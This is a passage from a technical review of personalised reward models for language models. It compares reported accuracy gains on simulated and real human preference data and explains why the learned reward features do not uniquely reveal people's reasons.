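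Another test drew the training raters from a different population than the held-out users. The users always had a 65% chance of liking each feature, while the raters' chance varied. The mismatch made both models less accurate, but it affected the pooled model much more, especially when the raters' chance was near 50%. An evenly split panel has no average preference for a pooled model to learn, but it still includes both people who like each feature and people who dislike it, which is what the reward-feature model needs. This suggests that a developer who plans to personalise should worry less about whether the panel's average matches the public's and more about whether the panel covers the range of tastes.

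### Two large language models at chance

Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a user's choices to two much larger language models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked each to judge an eleventh pair. Neither did better than guessing.

The experimenters suggest that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own judgement of quality, which has little to do with adverbs or vowels. To test this, they simulated a user who always prefers the answer that GPT-4 had rated as more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63% of this user's choices without examples and 62% with ten, and GPT-4o predicted 64% with ten. Both models did better when the user's taste resembled a language model's.

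The wording of the prompt may explain much of this. It included instructions to act as an impartial judge and to be "as objective as possible". It presented the ten choices as help in understanding the task, without mentioning that they all came from one person whose taste the model should predict. Following these instructions could easily lead a model to ignore the user's quirks. Both models also date from 2024, and newer ones have predicted real people's choices from examples more accurately.

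### Reward models as raters

In the experiments with 13 features, the experimenters defined the raters' preferences themselves. For a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Other developers had trained these models on human preferences, so no short formula was known to describe how they scored responses. The researchers held out each model in turn as the new user, used the others as training raters, and adapted to the held-out model using 50 comparisons from it.

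Reward models tend to agree with each other, since each reflects the average taste of many people. The experimenters therefore discarded every pair on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, in both the training and test sets. With eight raters, the remaining pairs split five to three or four to four. A pooled model makes the same prediction for every rater, so it is right for at most five of the eight on each pair, and its average accuracy cannot exceed 62.5%. With ten raters, the limit is 70%.

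Even with this help, the gains were smaller and less consistent than with the 13 features. In most cases the reward-feature model matched the pooled model and its refitted version or beat them significantly. The theory would predict uneven results with only seven or nine training raters, because a held-out rater may have tastes that none of the others share. The results may also depend on how closely the raters are related. Six of the eight UltraFeedback raters form three pairs, each from a single publisher, so some held-out raters had a closely related model in the training set and others did not.

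Barreto and colleagues conjecture that their method's advantage would grow if real people replaced the reward models, because averaging has made the simulated raters more alike than real people are. Real people may differ more from one another, but they are also less consistent than a reward model, which always gives the same response the same score. That inconsistency would reduce the advantage.

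### LoRe on mixtures of reward models

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM with many more users, each simulated as a weighted mix of the ten reward models. The table gives accuracy on the 1,000 held-out users at three levels of diversity, after nine comparisons from each user.

| Method | Very diverse | Moderately diverse | Nearly uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 76.1% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
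| Pooled model | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

Every method scores highly because the test pairs are easy. Each pair compares a user's favourite answer with their least favourite. Among the most diverse users, LoRe makes half as many errors as the pooled model. Its lead shrinks from seven points to three as the users become more alike. The other two personalised methods do no better than the pooled model in any setting, except for one lead of 0.1 points.

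LoRe has an advantage here that it would not have with people. Each simulated user combines ten scores using weights that are never negative and sum to one, and LoRe assumes that users combine scores in exactly this way. It therefore starts with the right formula, but it still has to learn the scores.

Lee and colleagues later ran LoRe and PReF on the same three kinds of users and measured lower accuracy. On held-out users, LoRe scored 88.6%, 88.7% and 92.5%, and PReF scored 81.1%, 82.4% and 90.4%. Compared with the pooled results of Bose and colleagues, LoRe's lead would be about two points in the first two settings and nothing in the third, though comparing separate experiments is only a rough guide. PReF reached about 94% on seen users in every setting, so most of its difficulty was with held-out users. Its weights can take any value, and a few choices from a held-out user may not constrain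 them enough.

### Raters played by a language model

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on raters simulated by GPT-4o. Their Attributes dataset has seven pairs of opposing traits, such as verbose or concise and polite or rude. Each user prefers one trait from each of two pairs, which gives 84 possible users. The researchers told GPT-4o which two traits to prefer, and it then chose between answers that it had written to display contrasting traits.

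With fewer than ten comparisons from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than the pooled model's. A separate model for each user needed more than 500 comparisons to match PReF. PReF beat the pooled model with five comparisons, whereas Barreto and colleagues' model needed more than five. PReF's task was easier than theirs, because each user had two tastes instead of 13 and the answers were made to differ in the qualities that users care about.

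Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with two other methods on Attributes. They call the results AUC in the text but win rates in the table caption, so only the ranking of the methods is safe to interpret.

| Comparisons from the new user | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

VPL does as well as PReF with five comparisons and stops improving after ten.

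The results that Shenfeld and colleagues label "PRISM" also come from role-play. They gave GPT-4o the profiles of the 1,500 participants, including each person's age, religion, values and wishes for AI behaviour. A smaller language model rewrote answers to suit particular profiles, and GPT-4o chose between the original and the rewritten answer on behalf of 50 participants per pair. This produced about 110,000 choices on 2,262 prompts. The table of choices by participant and answer pair is roughly 3% full, and 50 out of 1,500 participants is 3.3%, so GPT-4o's choices account for all of the entries. The labels therefore include none of the participants' own choices, and PReF's accuracy on "PRISM" measures how well it predicts GPT-4o's choices.

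### How role-played raters differ from people

*PRISM-X* found that simulated raters often disagreed with the people they simulated. The experimenters gave GPT-4o the profiles of returning PRISM participants and asked it to rank the four language models those participants had ranked. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations and 32.3% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%. The participants' own ratings gave the same favourite as their rankings in 68.8% of trials.

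Across all participants, GPT-4o's simulated rankings of the language models were almost perfectly correlated with the human rankings. But GPT-4o was poor at predicting which models each participant preferred, which is what a personalised reward model has to do.

Features learned from simulated raters could be useful even if the raters don't match particular people, as long as tastes vary among them in the same ways as among humans. But simulated users in *PRISM-X* had much more similar conversations than real users did, most of all about emotional wellbeing. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), which compares real and simulated preferences about designs, found that personas with detailed demographics and personalities made much the same choices as a persona with no such details. If a profile hardly affects the choices, a population of profiles will lack much of the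 variety that personalisation is supposed to capture.

Role-played raters can also make learning look too easy. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had people and GPT-4o edit summaries to suit an assigned audience, such as children or busy managers, while software tried to learn the right style from the edits. With GPT-4o as the editor, two learning methods each beat a version without learning after a single edited summary. With 30 human participants, one of the two methods showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. The other improved, but its eight participants seem to have just cut sentences, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method. The groups were small, and the participants were editing for others, not expressing their own tastes, but testing only on GPT-4o would have led to a different conclusion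 about the first method.

### Linear tastes and perfect consistency

Most of these simulations favour models that add up weighted features, because their simulated raters do the same. With the 13 features and with the mixtures in PersonalLLM, a weighted sum describes every simulated user exactly. The experiments can therefore show whether training finds suitable features when they exist, but not whether real people's preferences have this form. For example, a real person might stop caring about tone once an answer contains a mistake.

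The simulations can also be unfair to other methods. An encoder or a language model helps by using correlations between tastes, but there are none to use when each taste is set by a separate coin flip. What a language model has learned about people also doesn't help it predict the choices of a rater who likes vowels and dislikes alliteration. Failure on such raters is therefore weak evidence that a method would fail on humans.

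The raters' consistency affects the accuracy figures directly. Suppose that a person departs from their own taste in a fraction q of choices. A model that predicts their underlying taste with accuracy a will then match their actual choices with accuracy

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q$$

In the small retest described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices, which corresponds to q = 0.2 if every pair is equally uncertain. At that rate, the reward-feature model's accuracy would fall from 79% to 67% and the pooled model's from 63% to 58%, so the reward-feature model's lead would shrink from 16 points to less than 10.

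This calculation assumes that only the test choices are inconsistent. A real newcomer would make the same kind of mistakes in the adaptation comparisons, and the model would fit its weights to them. For a simple method that averages over a person's choices, the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 2.8 when q is 0.2. If a method needs 30 comparisons from a simulated rater, it might need more than 80 from a person.

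## Accuracy on real people

When real people supply the comparisons, personalised reward models usually beat pooled ones by less than three percentage points, and sometimes lose to them. The table gives the main results. Its last column compares two models within the same study. Accuracies are not comparable between studies, because each research group filters the data, forms the pairs and divides the people differently.

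| Dataset | Method | Study | Base model | Held-out users | Adaptation comparisons | Accuracy | Pooled model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | LoRe | Bose and colleagues | Skywork 8B | 643 | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% | +10.0 |
| PRISM | LoRe | Cai and colleagues | Skywork 8B | About 643 | Half of each person's data | 63.1% | 64.2% | −1.1 |
| PRISM | Meta Reward Modeling | Cai and colleagues | Skywork 8B | About 643 | Half of each person's data | 64.9% | 64.2% | +0.7 |
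| PRISM | LoRe | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B | 623 | About 10 | 59.7% | 60.2% | −0.5 |
| PRISM | Variational reward factorisation | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B | 623 | About 10 | 61.6% | 60.2% | +1.4 |
| PRISM | SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Ryan and colleagues | Llama 8B | 378 | Usually 5–15 | 62.7% | 64.3% | −1.6 |
| PRISM | SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Ryan and colleagues | Llama 70B | 378 | Usually 5–15 | 63.4% | 63.5% | −0.1 |
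| PRISM | P-GenRM | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 8B | Unclear | 3 | 65.3% | 63.3% | +2.0 |
| PRISM | P-GenRM | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 70B | Unclear | 3 | 66.2% | 63.4% | +2.8 |
| PRISM | P-GenRM, 24 evaluations | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 8B | Unclear | 3 | 68.1% | 63.3% | +4.8 |
| PRISM | Pooled model only | Raj | Qwen2.5 7B | 278 | None | – | 64.0% | – |
| Reddit TL;DR | LoRe | Bose and colleagues | Skywork 8B | 20 | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% | +2.4 |
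| Reddit TL;DR | LoRe | Cai and colleagues | Skywork 8B | 20 | 50 | 68.8% | 68.2% | +0.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Meta Reward Modeling | Cai and colleagues | Skywork 8B | 20 | 50 | 69.5% | 68.2% | +1.3 |
| Reddit TL;DR | LoRe | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 50 | 61.0% | 60.4% | +0.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Variational reward factorisation | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 50 | 62.4% | 60.4% | +2.0 |
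| Chatbot Arena | SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Ryan and colleagues | Llama 8B | 89 | Usually 5–15 | 69.7% | 68.3% | +1.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Ryan and colleagues | Llama 70B | 89 | Usually 5–15 | 72.2% | 71.5% | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | P-GenRM | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 8B | Unclear | 3 | 72.7% | 67.2% | +5.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | P-GenRM | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 70B | Unclear | 3 | 73.4% | 71.1% | +2.3 |
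| Chatbot Arena | P-GenRM, 24 evaluations | Zhang and colleagues | Llama 8B | Unclear | 3 | 75.9% | 67.2% | +8.7 |

The models in the TL;DR rows were trained on 150 comparisons from each seen user. In the rows with 24 evaluations, P-GenRM averages 16 evaluations written for the person and 8 written for similar users.

### New people, new prompts and equal data

Most of these studies test on people whose data was not used to train the shared part of the model. Bose and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues train that part on half the people and hold out the other half. Ryan and colleagues also hold out half of their users for testing, 378 from PRISM and 89 from Chatbot Arena.

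Some of the users on whom P-GenRM was tested may also have been in its training data. Zhang and colleagues use the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built, but they describe evaluation sets of 720 and 131 users, which is about the size of the whole benchmark rather than its test portion. They test new users separately on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from an online forum, but there three language models, rather than people, ranked the answers.

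PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so overlap between different participants is probably a small problem. Overlap within one person's data is more likely. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median PRISM user has 22 pairs on 14 prompts. If someone scored answer A above B and B above C, a model that adapts to those two pairs also gets the result for A and C. Bose and colleagues have about one comparison per conversation, which avoids most of this overlap. In TL;DR, several workers may have judged the same pair of summaries, and the three studies describe dividing the workers but not the posts. A repeated post would help the pooled model too, so it should affect the accuracies more than the differences between them.

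The pooled baselines are mostly fair. In the experiments of Bose and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues, the pooled model uses the same training comparisons and the same numbers from a frozen Skywork model as LoRe does. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% on PRISM for a version of Meta Reward Modeling that uses a newer Skywork model than the pooled baseline. They mark only this version as significantly better than the best rival. The table gives the version with the older Skywork model.

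In Ryan and colleagues' experiments, the pooled model has an advantage over some of the other models because it trains on unfiltered data, about 43,500 entries from PRISM and 23,000 from Chatbot Arena. The fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe does too. GPO, VPL and PAL need users with enough comparisons to adapt to, and the filtered benchmark has only 280 such training users from PRISM and 23 from Chatbot Arena. All three scored between 54% and 61%, well below the pooled model. Their low scores on Chatbot Arena are little evidence of whether their designs could work, because they had so few users to learn from.

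### The ten-point lead on PRISM

LoRe's result in the first row is the strongest published evidence that a few comparisons from a real person can greatly improve predictions. Bose and colleagues measured 71.0% accuracy on held-out users, against 61.0% for the pooled model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL. LoRe was as accurate for held-out users as for users in its training data, while PAL was almost 12 points less accurate for held-out users.

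Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly the same set of people, the same Skywork model and 20 random splits. LoRe scored 63.1%, a percentage point below their pooled model. Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model and more comparisons per person, and also found LoRe slightly below the pooled model. Both groups were comparing LoRe with their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. But LoRe beat the pooled model on TL;DR in both studies, so their implementations probably weren't broken.

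The baselines in the original experiment are also odd. The off-the-shelf Skywork model had not been trained on anyone in PRISM, so over 20 random splits it should do about equally well on seen and held-out users, but it scored 58.8% on seen users and 57.3% on held-out users. The pooled model's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.0%. In Cai and colleagues' version, neither model's accuracy differed by more than 0.1 points between the groups. An unlucky division of people might explain part of the pooled model's low score on held-out users, but not LoRe's high one. Until someone reproduces LoRe's ten-point lead, it should carry little weight against the two experiments in which no such lead appeared.

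### How much could be luck

Raj trained a pooled model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 5,402 comparisons from 278 others. It was right 64.0% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{5402}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points either way. They are not independent, because each person supplies about 19 of them and some people are easier to predict than others. The usual correction multiplies the margin by $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$, where m is the number of comparisons per person and ρ is the correlation between the model being right on one of a person's comparisons and on another. If ρ is 0.05, the margin grows to 1.8 points, and if ρ is 0.1 it grows to 2.2. Forming several pairs from one set of scores makes the comparisons still more alike.

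A difference between two models tested on the same comparisons is more precise, because the comparisons on which they make the same prediction don't affect it. Suppose that two models disagree on 540 of Raj's 5,402 comparisons, or 10%. A lead of one point means that one model is right on 297 of these and the other on 243. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in fifty, and a gap of at least 0.7 points about one time in ten. Because the comparisons are clustered, chance would produce gaps of either size more often than this.

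A gain of one point is near the limit of what a test of this size can detect, and most gains on PRISM are about that size. Bose and colleagues and Cai and colleagues each repeated their experiments with 20 random splits, so their results don't depend on one lucky or unlucky split. But the splits all draw on the same 1,300 or so participants, so a small lead that holds across them might still disappear with a new group of people.

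### Smaller gains on PRISM

Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 0.7 points, but much of that gain may not come from adapting to individuals. Cai and colleagues found only a slight improvement from using two reward features instead of one, and no noticeable gain from adding more. With a single feature, all users whose weights have the same sign get the same ranking of answers, so if one feature does almost as well as two, most of the accuracy must come from the shared feature. However, Cai and colleagues also report that accuracy rises as held-out users supply more comparisons, so adaptation has some effect.

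Lee and colleagues found a lead of 1.4 points for variational reward factorisation, averaged over five runs that each varied by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Its advantage is clearer in the Bradley–Terry penalty, which also takes confidence into account. A model that always gives both answers a 50% chance has an average penalty of 0.693. On PRISM, their pooled model picked the right answer 60% of the time but had a penalty of 0.686, hardly better. It was overconfident, and giving every prediction a confidence of 60% would have lowered its penalty to 0.673. Variational reward factorisation reached 0.635. Shrinking all of the pooled model's score gaps by the same factor might achieve some of this improvement without personalisation.

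SynthesizeMe most directly tests adding a person's history to an existing reward model. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned the same language models on the same data, with and without personas and past comparisons in the prompt. On PRISM, adding both made no model more accurate. Personas alone raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.5% to 64.0%, well within the 1.7-point margin of error. The researchers recommend the method mainly for prompting language models that have not been fine-tuned as reward models.

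The evidence for a real gain is strongest for P-GenRM. Its lead of two to three points on PRISM is about two and a half times the standard error across five runs, and with 24 evaluations the lead is nearly five points. However, the setting with 24 evaluations was the best of nine that Zhang and colleagues tried on the test comparisons, which somewhat inflates its lead. Most of the improvement also comes from averaging evaluations, since accuracy was almost as high (67.7%) with 32 evaluations for the person and none for similar users.

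The comparison between P-GenRM and the pooled model also reflects differences other than personalisation. P-GenRM learned from evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 and reasons in writing before giving a score, while the pooled model does neither. There is some evidence that the person's own history matters. P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM was 65.3% with a single evaluation based on the person's own choices, but 57.7% when it scored answers only as eight similar users would. However, the wrong person's history can mislead a model that has learned to rely on history. A better control would train the same model to reason about answers without any history.

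Making the pooled model bigger does not help much on PRISM either. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 points between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ryan and colleagues found that the larger model did slightly worse. Size matters more among smaller models. Raj's model with 7 billion parameters beat one with half a billion by about three points. Better training labels may help more than size. When Raj relabelled the training comparisons, accuracy on new participants rose by 8.8 points for one language model and 12.9 for another. Raj trained these language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so they may have started with lower accuracy than the reward models in the table.

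### Reddit summaries

The evidence for personalisation is more consistent on TL;DR, where each held-out worker supplies 50 comparisons. LoRe beat the pooled model in all three studies, and the newer methods from Cai et al. and Lee et al. also beat it.

LoRe's lead over the pooled model depends on how well the pooled model has been trained. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe led by 6.2 points (66.2% against 60.0%) with 100 comparisons from each seen worker. With 150, the pooled model improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by 0.5, which cut the lead to 2.4. Even the larger setting used less than a tenth of the roughly 2,000 training comparisons available from each worker. In Cai and colleagues' version, the pooled model already reached 67.8% with 100 comparisons per worker, and LoRe's lead was under a point in both settings.

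These two studies again show why accuracies from different experiments should not be mixed. Both tested an off-the-shelf Skywork model on held-out TL;DR workers without training it on the dataset, but it scored 57.3% in one study and 62.6% in the other. The test comparisons, or the way the software presented them to the model, must therefore have differed.

In Lee and colleagues' version, the 20 held-out workers have about 1,150 test comparisons each, so the limited number of comparisons adds a margin of error of only 0.6 points to the average accuracy for these particular workers. The average is a less certain estimate for workers in general, because there are only 20 held-out workers, or 40 over all the splits. If accuracy varies between workers with a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin for that estimate is 1.8 points with 20 workers. The uncertainty in the gains likewise depends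 on how much they vary between workers. Publishing the gain for each of the 40 workers would show whether a method helps most of them a little or a few of them a lot.

### Chatbot Arena

The largest apparent gains outside the original LoRe experiment are on Chatbot Arena, which also has the smallest test set. Every accuracy that Ryan and colleagues report for their fine-tuned models corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 284, so the test set evidently had 284 comparisons. A test set of that size gives a margin of error of 5.3 points at 71% accuracy, which matches the one they report. SynthesizeMe's lead is two comparisons (0.7 points) with the 70-billion-parameter model and four comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model.

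P-GenRM beats the smaller pooled model by 5.5 points, about twice the standard error across runs, and the larger one by 2.3 points, less than one standard error. These errors only cover variation between runs. They leave out the uncertainty from which comparisons happened to be in the test, which is a bigger concern when there are so few.

Zhang and colleagues also trained P-GenRM with different numbers of past comparisons per user. Accuracy was 59.8% with one, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two, P-GenRM was less accurate than the pooled model, which needs none. They argue that three comparisons are the fewest that can show a consistent pattern. Even so, it would be strange for the third to add eight points and the fourth nothing. The standard errors are about two points, so some of the jump may be chance.

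Ryan and colleagues found a smoother pattern when they prompted a 70-billion-parameter language model with a user's history, without fine-tuning. As the history grew from 2 to 15 comparisons, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points per added comparison. They could test larger histories only on users who had made enough comparisons, so the group of users changes as the history grows.

### The worst-served people

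Cai and colleagues report accuracy for the held-out PRISM users whom each version of their model predicted worst.

| Version | All users | Worst 50% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 53.2% | 43.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra emphasis on badly predicted users | 64.5% | 52.7% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Without learned starting weights | 63.1% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 36.1% |

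Cai and colleagues' figures are no evidence that the model serves some people worse than others, even though its measured accuracy for the worst fifth is lower than guessing would give. The groups consist of whoever had the lowest measured accuracy, and with only a few test comparisons per person, some people will have low accuracy through bad luck. If each person had nine test comparisons, about as many as in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each, luck alone would give an accuracy of 53% for the worst half, 42% for the worst fifth and 37% for the worst tenth. These percentages are very close to what Cai and colleagues found, though the match may be partly a coincidence because the actual number of test comparisons varies from person to person.

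Learned starting weights and the extra emphasis on badly predicted users both seem to help everyone slightly, as the versions differ by similar amounts in every column. The learned weights add 1.8 points both for all users and for the worst tenth. The extra emphasis adds 0.4 points overall and 0.7 for the worst tenth.

Zhang and colleagues instead sort the PRISM comparisons into 50 groups by the preferences that P-GenRM inferred, which avoids choosing people by their results. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The median group had 105 comparisons, and chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 4.7 points in groups of that size. So these results, too, fit a model that predicts every group equally well. Experimenters would need many more comparisons from each person to find out whether the model predicts anyone's preferences poorly.

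### Predictions by general-purpose language models

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance at predicting the preferences of Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters. Newer models do better than chance on real people, even with no information about the person. The table shows models' accuracy when prompted without personal information, and when prompted with both a SynthesizeMe persona and past comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested o3, and Ryan and colleagues tested the other models.

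| Model | Chatbot Arena, no history | Chatbot Arena, with history | PRISM, no history | PRISM, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9% | 61.8% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.2% | 64.7% | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 66.4% | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| o3 | 64.5% | 67.7% | 56.3% | 58.5% |

These results overturn the finding of chance performance, but mainly because real people often like answers that language models rate highly, unlike the simulated raters, whose preferences were about adverbs and vowels. Including the person's history raises accuracy by between half a point and three points on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, it helps three of the models and slightly hurts the two Gemini models. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the Gemini models on the public Chatbot Arena votes, which would raise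 their scores without any history.

The benchmark also makes language models look worse than they are, because its filter removed the pairs on which AI judges agreed. A fine-tuned pooled model has an advantage because it was trained on thousands of the dataset's own comparisons. With a more elaborate prompt from Zhang and colleagues, o3 reached 69.1% on Chatbot Arena, above their 8-billion-parameter pooled model and below their 70-billion-parameter one. With the same prompt, o3 reached 63.9% on PRISM, level with the pooled models, but there the prompt also included what participants had written about the answers they wanted and their ratings of qualities such as factual accuracy.

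All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may make better use of a person's history. GPT-5 clearly benefited from it in the study by Balepur and colleagues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 72% to 76% for Gemini 3 Flash in three subject areas, the best result among the frontier models it covers. These scores are hard to compare with those on PRISM because the benchmark's labels probably follow fixed criteria rather than people's own choices between answers. Its oracle, which marks the best achievable result, is nearly perfect. That would be unlikely if the labels were people's own choices, since people in the small retest described earlier repeated only 68% of theirs.

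What people write about themselves may help predict their preferences as much as their past choices do. On a separate sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues gave o3 one kind of personal information at a time. Accuracy was 62.4% with none, 63.3% with demographic details, 64.0% with a persona inferred from past choices and 64.2% with the person's own instructions for how an AI should behave. It rose to 66.2% when o3 had the persona, the instructions and the person's ratings of how much various qualities matter.

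## Why accurate prediction does not reveal the reasons

A reward model that predicts someone's choices well has not necessarily learned why the person makes them. Barreto and colleagues write that each feature their reward-feature model learns "can be interpreted as a criterion used by humans to express their preferences", and that a rater's weight on a feature represents how much the rater values that criterion. If they are right, a developer could learn a person's reasons from a short list of weights.

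Accurate prediction can't establish why people prefer one answer to another, because models with very different features can make identical predictions. In the main experiment, the simulated raters judged answers by 13 features and the model learned 32, so at least 19 of the learned features must be duplicates, mixtures or something the raters did not use.

### Mixing the features

Suppose two qualities of an answer, length and formality, explain everybody's choices. One person cares only about length, so their weights are 1 for length and 0 for formality. Another cares only about formality, so their weights are 0 and 1. We can replace the two features with their sum and their difference (length minus formality). Length is half the sum plus half the difference, so the first person's weights become ½ and ½. Formality is half the sum minus half the difference, so the second person's weights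 become ½ and −½.

The table compares the two versions on a pair of answers in which X is 2 units longer than Y and 1 unit less formal.

| Features | X minus Y | Weights, length lover | Weights, formality lover | Reward gap, length lover | Reward gap, formality lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, formality | 2, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum, difference | 1, 3 | ½, ½ | ½, −½ | 2 | −1 |

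Both versions give the length lover an 88% chance of preferring X and the formality lover a 27% chance. They also make the same predictions for every other pair, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. But their weights suggest different reasons for people's preferences. In the first version, the two people have nothing in common. In the second, they are equally fond of answers that are both long and formal, and disagree only about answers that are long and casual.

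Shenfeld and colleagues note the general result. Let R be any invertible matrix, which is a way of mixing the features that can be undone. Then

$$w_h^\top \phi = \left(w_h^\top R^{-1}\right)\left(R\,\phi\right)$$

so the developer can mix the features, undo the mixing in the weights and leave every reward unchanged.

Testing a reward model on new people does not reveal the reasons for their preferences. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximum likelihood gives the same fitted predictions whether it starts from the original features or from an invertible mixture of them. If the features are mixed, the weights fitted to a new person are mixed to match.

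A penalty on large weights can make some mixtures fit better than others, but it doesn't narrow them down to one. Shenfeld and colleagues use one to handle the features' scale, but the sum of squared weights stays the same when the axes rotate. For example, if the developer divides the sum and difference of the two features by √2, the weights become 0.71 and ±0.71, and each person's squared weights still add up to 1.

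To interpret their features, Shenfeld and colleagues describe the principal components of their data, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by how much of the variation each explains. These directions are well defined, but they need not match the criteria people use. Suppose that liking for length and liking for formality vary equally between people and have a correlation of 0.5. The principal components are then the sum and the difference of the two tastes, which explain 75% and 25% of the variation. The simulated users in their Attributes data were an easier case, because each received two traits at random and tastes for different qualities were nearly unrelated.

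### Weights that must sum to one

Bose and colleagues require each person's weights in LoRe to be non-negative and sum to one. This rules out the version with the sum and the difference, since one of its weights is −½, but other mixtures remain. The developer can multiply everyone's weights by an invertible matrix with no negative entries whose columns each sum to one, such as

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

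The length lover now has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the formality lover has 0.2 and 0.8. To compensate, the first feature becomes 4/3 of length minus 1/3 of formality, and the second becomes 4/3 of formality minus 1/3 of length. Answers X and Y differ by 3 on the new first feature and −2 on the new second feature. The reward gap is therefore still 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 for the length lover and 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1 for the formality lover. Any other matrix of this kind fits the training comparisons equally well.

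Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022) say in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* that models with this structure are never identifiable unless the developer adds further requirements. With three features, each person's tastes are a point inside a triangle whose corners are the features, and any larger triangle around the same points fits the data equally well. The larger triangle may predict new people's preferences better, because it can represent tastes more extreme than those of the training users.

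One could also require the triangle to be as small as possible. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) restates a theorem that this recovers the true features, in some order, if people's weights are spread widely enough. LoRe's training does not include this requirement, and adding it can give misleading results when the spread is too narrow. For example, suppose the most one-sided people in the data put 0.8 of their weight on one quality and 0.2 on the other. The smallest region then has its corners at those people, so the model represents them as caring about only one quality.

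These theorems also start from a table of scores, whereas a developer has only people's choices, and very few from each person. Vu Thanh and colleagues prove uniqueness for features with known upper and lower limits, but acknowledge that their result does not cover tables with missing entries.

### What the comparisons do determine

Comparisons still rule out most sets of features. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies models that score each option by multiplying two learned lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The reward-feature model does this with a person's weights and an answer's features. The paper proves that if two such models make the same predictions on sufficiently varied data, the features of one are an invertible linear transformation of the features of the other.

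The proof is short when there are only two answers to choose from. Equal probabilities imply equal reward gaps. Take as many people as there are features, and stack their weights into a matrix W for one model and W′ for the other. If Δ and Δ′ are the two models' feature differences for the same pair of answers, then

$$W\Delta = W'\Delta' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta' = (W')^{-1}W\Delta$$

and the same mixing matrix applies to every pair. This works only if the people are varied enough for both matrices to be invertible. If everyone cared exactly half as much about formality as about length, the data would reveal only one feature, length plus half of formality.

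Roeder and colleagues also trained two networks on the same text and plotted the two numbers that each network produced for each example in a set. The plots looked different, but a single linear transformation made one closely resemble the other.

The data therefore determine the space that the features span, which is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. They do not determine which axes describe that space, so Barreto and colleagues' claim is plausible for the features taken together, but not for each one separately.

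Some questions about reasons have the same answer whichever axes the model uses, even though the weight on "feature 1" depends on the axes. One such question is how much a specified change to the text affects the reward. If an answer becomes one unit longer and nothing else about it changes, the length lover's reward rises by 1 with the original features. With the sum and the difference, both features rise by 1, so the reward rises by ½ + ½ = 1.

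### Qualities that go together

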